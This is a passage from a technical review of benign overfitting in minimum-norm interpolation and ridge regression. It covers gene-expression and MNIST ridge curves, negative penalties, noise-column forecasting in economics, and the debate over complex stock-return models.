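A small amount of added variance can make junk features harmful. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, the first set has one feature of variance 1 and n³ junk features of variance 1/n⁴. The second set is a copy of the first with some independent variation added, mainly a variance of 1/n² in each of cn directions, for a constant c. The total added variance is about c/n, which vanishes as n grows but is larger than the total variance of the original junk. With n = 300 and c = 5, the effective rank of the tail, R, falls from 27 million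 in the first set to about 2,900 in the combination. The ratio n/R stays at about 0.10 as n grows, so interpolation is no longer consistent. The junk design with ten features per observation has the same ratio, so the damage is small, but it persists at any sample size.

In the most surprising example, interpolation is benign on each of two feature sets but not on their combination. Both sets have one strong feature and n³ junk features. The second set's strong feature equals the first's plus a small independent part, U, with variance 1/log n. Almost all the variation in the label comes from U, but the first set contains no information about U. The label has two components whose covariances with the second set's strong feature cancel, so that feature is uncorrelated with the label. Neither set alone allows useful predictions, so on each one the interpolator matches the best linear predictor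 by predicting values close to zero.

With both sets, subtracting one strong feature from the other recovers U and makes the label perfectly predictable, so the Bayes error falls from about 1 to zero. But the junk has a combined variance greater than n, so its implicit penalty shrinks nearly everything. At n = 300, the interpolator keeps less than 2 percent of the coefficient along the difference between the two strong features. The interpolator's excess error therefore stays above one half with probability tending to 1.

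The example violates the certificate because the total variance is too large for the sample size, and its signal lies in a relatively weak direction. The test error was already about 1, so combining the sets hardly changes it. Interpolation fails here because it does not achieve the improvement that the combined features make possible. Checking each set separately could not have revealed this possible improvement.

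For classification, Liu and Xia fit the minimum-norm interpolator to labels of 1 and −1 and use only the sign of its prediction, so shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor does no harm, unlike in regression. Accuracy depends on the error from the irrelevant features relative to the signal that remains after shrinkage. Combining two sets of features can raise or lower either quantity, so every outcome is possible, including a harmful combination of two benign sets. In one of their constructions, adding the second set makes regression fail while classification from the same features remains benign.

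## Real data: implicit penalties, added noise columns and measured spectra

In almost every example so far, someone chose the feature variances, the true coefficients and the noise. With real data, an analyst has only features and labels and must infer from a ridge curve or an estimated spectrum whether the weak features behave like junk.

### Ridge curves for gene-expression data

Kobak and colleagues started with data from a study of liver toxicity in 64 rats, which recorded the expression levels of 3,116 genes and ten clinical chemistry measurements for each rat. They standardised all the variables, used ridge regression to predict each clinical measurement from the gene expression levels, and estimated the error at each penalty by ten-fold cross-validation.

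With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error curves had a clear minimum at a positive penalty, and smaller penalties gave much larger errors. The curves looked similar with 75 genes. With all 3,116 genes, the steep rise in error at small penalties mostly disappeared. For five of the ten measurements, the error was lowest at the smallest penalty tried, and for four others it was close to its minimum there. Kobak and colleagues saw the same effect in several other genomic data sets with far more genes than samples.

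Double descent explains part of this contrast. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 57 or 58 rats, so a regression on 50 or 75 genes is near the peak, while one on 3,116 genes, about 54 per training rat, is far past it. The flat curves at 3,116 genes are still informative, because the non-benign design has a U-shaped curve however many features it has.

Kobak and colleagues conclude that a few high-variance directions of gene expression predict the measurements and that the many weak directions act as a ridge penalty. Low noise could produce a similar error curve. If the noise variance in the non-benign design were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the random-matrix formula would give a test error of about 0.005 for tuned ridge and about 0.010 for the interpolator, compared with a null error of 2.26. Interpolation would still double the error, but the curve would look flat on a plot scaled to the null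 error. The ratio of the two errors is therefore more informative than their difference, and the measurements that the genes predict poorly are the best test of the ridge explanation.

Sampling error is also large with only 64 rats. If the prediction errors are roughly Gaussian, the standard error of a cross-validated mean squared error is about 18 percent of its value. Comparisons between penalties are more precise because they use the same rats, but a modest rise in error at the interpolating end could still go unnoticed.

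### Penalties below zero

For the five measurements whose error was lowest at the end of the range, the best penalty might be zero or negative. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 observations of many correlated features, with the signal along the features' strongest direction. The best penalty became negative when there were more than about 600 features.

According to the random-matrix formula, a negative explicit penalty helps only slightly. With 1,000 features, the implicit penalty is about 950, while the single coefficient that carries the signal needs only about 10. An explicit penalty of −940 would remove the excess, but the matrix inverted in the ridge solution becomes singular at about −560, and the noise in the estimate grows well before that. The best compromise, which Kobak and colleagues found at −150, lowers the test error only from 1.26 to 1.24 times the noise variance.

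They also tested MNIST, a real data set of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 2,000 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the pixels, and predicted the digit's value from 64 training images. Averaged over 100 training sets, no positive penalty did better than zero. In the 80 training sets where the smallest eigenvalue of XX' was above 100, the average error was lowest at a penalty of about −80. In the other 20, the error diverged at a penalty between −100 and zero. An analyst can avoid this by computing that eigenvalue from the features before choosing a penalty. The benefit of a negative penalty is again small. For penalties between −100 and 100, the average errors in the 80 sets lie between about 4.3 and 4.6, while the digits themselves have a variance of about 8.

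*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) works out when a negative penalty is best, for n and d growing in proportion. A larger penalty always reduces the error from noise, but its effect on the error from shrinkage depends on where the signal lies. If the coefficients tend to be larger in directions of higher variance, adding a penalty to the interpolator increases the shrinkage error, so the best penalty is negative when there is little enough noise. If they tend to be larger in directions of lower variance, a positive penalty helps even without noise. With fewer features than observations, the best penalty is never negative.

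This explains why the effect was absent from earlier theory, which covered only cases where either the features or the signal had no preferred direction. In those cases the best penalty is positive. Wu and Xu also let the penalty differ between directions. The best choice penalises each direction in inverse proportion to the expected square of its true coefficient. With those weights, the best overall penalty is proportional to the noise variance, so it cannot be negative. A negative penalty in ordinary ridge regression therefore compensates for penalising all directions equally. Setting the weights requires knowledge of the signal that an analyst rarely has.

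Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, replaced this ordering of the coefficients with a weaker condition that also depends on the noise level and can hold when the signal is split equally between the strongest and the weakest direction. They also let the distribution change after training. A negative penalty can then be best even with fewer features than observations. For example, if the true coefficients double between training and testing, the predictor needs larger coefficients than a fit to the training data would give.

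In their MNIST experiment, they removed some digits from the test images only. With the squared errors divided by n, the best penalty was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without the fours, zero without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. The table gives 1.44 for removing the ones as well, but according to the caption the penalties become steadily more negative, so a minus sign is probably missing.

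*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) has a similar theme but supports a different claim. It covers regressions with fewer features than observations, where a positive penalty is already in place and the signal lies in weak directions. Kim and Oh prove that reducing the penalty can help in this setting. Their "negative adjustment" is relative to the existing penalty, however, and the total stays positive. In their first experiment, test error rises from 0.1477 at a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1499 at zero and 0.1521 at −0.0053. It reaches 0.4768 at −0.018, close to where the solution breaks down.

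### Adding noise to economic forecasts

Economists often have about as many predictors as observations, which puts their regressions near the double-descent peak. In *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) recommend adding columns of random numbers to move away from the peak.

They assume that a few unobserved factors, such as the state of the business cycle, drive both the label and the predictors. Each predictor then carries a little information about the factors, so the best linear model has many small coefficients. Selecting only a few predictors loses information. Even selecting exactly the informative predictors leaves an excess error that does not vanish if their number is proportional to n.

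The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a table of independent standard normal numbers, with one row per observation and many columns, and append it to the predictors.
2. Fit the minimum-norm interpolator to the widened table.
3. Keep only the coefficients of the original predictors and use them for the forecast.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers, 50 times in the applications, and average the forecasts.

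Since each noise column has variance 1, the number of columns sets the strength of the penalty, and the analyst has to choose that number. For data without a time order, Liao and colleagues use leave-one-out cross-validation. This needs no refitting, because the error has a formula. If G is the inverse of XX', an interpolator fitted to every observation except i has an error on i equal to the ith entry of GY divided by the ith diagonal entry of G. For time series, they fit the interpolator on a rolling window and measure its error on the periods that follow.

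If the analyst keeps the noise coefficients, the bounds on the excess error contain, up to constants, the terms 1/n, n/p and p/(ψn), where p is the total number of columns and ψ measures the strength of the factors. These terms match the three conditions for consistency of the minimum-norm interpolator, because the number of strong directions is fixed, the tail has about p directions of similar variance, and the squared length of the true coefficient vector is of order 1/ψ. With p₀ original predictors, dropping the noise coefficients and averaging over draws replaces n/p in the variance with np₀/p². In the inflation application below, this lowers the term from 0.23 to 0.04, ignoring constants.

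Adding past values of the series being forecast does not have the same effect. An autoregression with p lags, AR(p), predicts the next value from the last p values, so a series of length T yields only T − p training observations. Liao and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm forecasts from AR(p) and AR(T − p) are identical.

For example, in the series 1, 2, 3, a one-lag model is fitted to predict 2 from 1 and 3 from 2. The least-squares coefficient is (1 × 2 + 2 × 3)/(1² + 2²) = 1.6, so the forecast is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8. With two lags, there is one training observation, with features (1, 2) and label 3. The exact fit with the smallest norm is (0.6, 1.2), and the forecast is again 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 3 = 4.8. In general, moving from p to T − p lags transposes the feature matrix and swaps the training labels with the features of the new observation, which leaves the forecast unchanged. With 100 values,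 an interpolating model with 80 lags therefore gives the same forecast as an ordinary regression on 20 lags.

### The three applications

The inflation forecasts use FRED-MD, a public collection of monthly US economic series, to predict changes in the inflation rate one month ahead. The growth forecasts use 60 characteristics of 90 countries. Half of the countries are used for training and half for testing, and the results are averaged over 50 random splits. The third application predicts the equity premium, the return on US stocks above the risk-free rate, between 1960 and 2024.

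| Application | Training observations | Original predictors | Total columns | Noise columns added | Lasso | Ridge | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, mean squared error | 120 | 102 | 526 | 0.982 | 1.103 | 1.102 | 1.122 |
| Growth, mean squared error | 45 | 60 | 396 | 0.940 | 1.262 | 1.193 | 1.073 |
| Equity premium, annual R² | 20 | 15 | 1,000 | 1.81% | −14.49% | −11.92% | −173% |
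| Equity premium, quarterly R² | 80 | 15 | 4,000 | 1.08% | −4.55% | −2.29% | −35.5% |
| Equity premium, monthly R² | 240 | 15 | 12,000 | 0.37% | −0.46% | −1.59% | −8.8% |

The last four columns compare forecasting methods. Principal components regression predicts from a few estimated factors. The out-of-sample R² is positive when the squared forecast errors are smaller than those of the historical mean return.

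The most striking result is for growth, where the paper's introduction gives a mean squared error of 20.24 for the interpolator with the original 60 predictors, against about 1.0 with added noise. The detailed results give about 14 instead of 20.24. Both figures are for a regression with 60 predictors and 45 observations, which is close to the peak, so any reasonable penalty would have removed most of the error. The 21 percent gain over ridge regression is a better measure of the benefit. The introduction's R² for the equity premium, about 1.2 percent, also differs from the three values in the detailed results.

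The growth error stays stable up to more than 34,000 columns, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. It may instead be stable because a constant forecast does almost as well as the best one. If the predictors are standardised, as the use of unit-variance noise suggests, the eigenvalues of the original 45 by 45 matrix XX' add up to 60 × 45 = 2,700. A penalty of 34,000 then keeps at most 7 percent of the fit in any direction, so the forecast is nearly constant. If the error is still about as low at that penalty, most of the improvement from 20.24 comes from reducing overfitting, and little from finding a signal.

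The same calculation applies to the equity premium, where the chosen number of columns is about 50 times the number of observations. With 15 standardised predictors, no direction can keep more than about 23 percent of its fit. The procedure works here by shrinking the forecasts heavily.

### Noise columns against tuned ridge

Adding noise columns beats ridge regression in every row of the table, and Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. With m noise columns collected in a matrix N, the procedure adds NN' to XX', whereas ridge regression adds λI. The average of NN' is mI, so they compare the procedure with ridge regression at λ = m. The shrinkage formula is convex in the added matrix, so by Jensen's inequality the random matrix NN' shrinks the coefficients less, on average, than its mean mI would.

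This is correct, but a smaller ridge penalty would also shrink them less. The comparison fixes the penalty at m, so it does not show that noise columns beat ridge regression with a tuned penalty.

A standard approximation from random matrix theory suggests that they hardly can. Averaged over many noise draws, the procedure is approximately ridge regression with the penalty λ̄ that solves

λ̄ = m − (λ̄/(λ̄ + e₁) + … + λ̄/(λ̄ + eₙ)),

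where e₁ to eₙ are the eigenvalues of the original XX'. Each fraction is between 0 and 1, so λ̄ lies between m − n and m. The 424 noise columns in the inflation forecasts act like a ridge penalty between 304 and 424. For the monthly equity premium, the range is 11,745 to 11,985, so the procedure is practically the same as ridge regression with a penalty of about 12,000.

Yet ridge regression has an R² of −1.59 percent there, while the regression with added noise columns has 0.37 percent. Unless the two programs treat the intercept or the scale of the predictors differently, nearly all of this gap must come from the choice of penalty. Liao and colleagues chose the number of noise columns by rolling-window validation on data from before 1960, but they tuned ridge regression by five-fold cross-validation, which can easily select too small a penalty when the signal is this weak. The paper does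 not include a fair test, which would choose the ridge penalty by the same rolling-window procedure.

The simulations in the paper are closer to a fair test, because both methods use the same informative predictors and similar cross-validation. With 100 observations, 200 predictors and four equally strong factors, the mean squared error is 2.15 with noise columns and 2.17 with ridge regression. With 300 predictors, it is 2.40 and 2.41. When the factors differ in strength, the gap is slightly larger, at 2.85 against 2.93 with 200 predictors and 3.32 against 3.41 with 300. Liao and colleagues attribute this to noise columns shrinking stronger factors less, which they say a single ridge penalty cannot reproduce. But ridge regression also shrinks strong directions less than weak ones, and in the approximation above the two methods do so in the same way. The differences are all under 3 percent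 and could come from the tuning or from the approximation's error at 100 observations.

### The dispute over stock returns

Much larger models have also appeared to predict stock returns well. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. The working-paper version reports that both the R² and the Sharpe ratio (a portfolio's average excess return divided by its standard deviation) generally rise with the number of parameters, even with minimal regularisation. The largest model turns a handful of economic predictors into 12,000 random Fourier features and trains on 12 months of data.

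Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, disputes the interpretation. The prediction of a minimum-norm interpolator can be written as

prediction = k'(XX')⁻¹Y,

where k contains the dot products between the new observation's features and those of each training observation. However many features there are, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. Nagel points out that with many random Fourier features, the model closely approximates a kernel regression on the original predictors. The weights then depend on how similar each training month's predictors are to the current ones.

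Economic predictors change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are usually the most recent. The forecast becomes an average of past returns weighted toward recent months, which amounts to a momentum strategy that buys after prices have risen. Similarity also falls when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy takes smaller positions at those times. Nagel tested this explanation on artificial data in which returns tend to reverse. The model built the same momentum strategy and performed poorly. Its success on historical data therefore depended on momentum having worked in that period, which the model had not learned from the training data.

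*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (August 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the large model with one that has only an intercept. It fits the large model with 12,000 features, 12 months of data and no explicit penalty. The returns of the two models' portfolios have a correlation of 0.82 before 1975, 0.91 after it and 0.86 overall. The paper attributes this to shrinkage of all the slope coefficients towards zero, which leaves the historical average as the forecast. The formula above gives the same result when the current month resembles none of the training months, since k is then close to zero. An average of the last 12 returns is itself a simple momentum signal, so this finding is compatible with Nagel's. Over the full period, the intercept-only portfolio leaves about a quarter of the variance in the large model's portfolio returns unexplained.

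The large model is thus an example of bleeding, in which the weak features absorb the signal along with the noise. This raises the test error very little in return prediction. If the best possible forecast has an R² of 1 percent, the null error is only about 1 percent above the Bayes error. A model that has lost its signal then looks almost optimal, so a good test error is weak evidence that interpolation preserves signals.

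Two other papers use the same set-up for different purposes. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) studies what happens when the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training. It uses 600 features for 12 months because, it argues, the empirical benefit of complexity disappears beyond 50 features per observation. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) fits ridge regressions on up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable the data are. A model can fail to learn a relationship that exists, so returns could be more predictable than its forecasts indicate. Nagel's criticism concerns what the 12-month model learns and does not imply that returns are unpredictable.

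### Measured spectra

The theorems use the true covariance spectrum, but for a given sample size its effect can be estimated from the features alone. Write e₁ to eₙ for the eigenvalues of the full matrix XX'. Wu and Xu's error formula implies that the multiplier, the factor by which interpolation inflates the noise and the shrinkage bias, is approximately

n × (1/e₁² + … + 1/eₙ²) / (1/e₁ + … + 1/eₙ)².

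If all the eigenvalues are equal, as they nearly are when there are very many junk features, the multiplier is 1. If half of them are a hundred times smaller than the rest, it is about 2. The formula requires features that are mixtures of independent variables, so on real data it gives only a first estimate.

For Imanov and colleagues' digit images, the predicted multiplier is 2.1 and the simulated one is 2.3, about the same as in the non-benign design. Kobak and colleagues' digit features also have an uneven spectrum. The squares of each image's 2,000 features sum to 1,000, so the eigenvalues of XX' average 1,000 before centring. In the worst training set, the smallest eigenvalue was 40, or 4 percent of the average. With 64 observations of 2,000 independent junk features of equal variance, the smallest would be about 67 percent of the average.

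Yet on those features no positive penalty improved on interpolation, probably because digit labels contain almost no errors. A spectrum that absorbs noise poorly may do no harm when there is little noise to absorb. Adding random noise to the labels and plotting the ridge curve again would distinguish between the two explanations, for digits as well as for gene expression.

The inflation data alone have too few features for overfitting to be benign. Liao and colleagues report that standard criteria find 8 to 10 factors in FRED-MD, which explain 50 to 62 percent of the total variation. The rest is spread over at most 94 directions, fewer than the 120 observations in each window, so exact fitting is generally impossible without extra columns. Adding the 424 noise columns raises the effective rank of the tail to at most about 500. The ratio n/R is then at least 0.24, which would add considerable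 prediction error if the procedure kept the noise coefficients.

None of these measurements establishes an overfitting class, because each was made at one sample size, and the classes describe what happens as n grows. An analyst would have to repeat the calculation on increasingly large samples and see whether the multiplier falls towards 1, levels off above it or keeps growing.

For neural networks, the older evidence is less direct. The image classifiers that Mallinar and colleagues trained on noisy labels in 2022 behaved like the tempered class, but the evidence for this is their test errors, not a spectrum. Wu and Xu found in 2020 that a zero or negative penalty can also be best for certain two-layer networks. The multiplier for a trained network can be calculated by treating its last hidden layer as a set of fixed features and using their eigenvalues. The calculation should use observations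 from outside the training set, because a network that has fitted noisy labels may have adapted its features to that noise.
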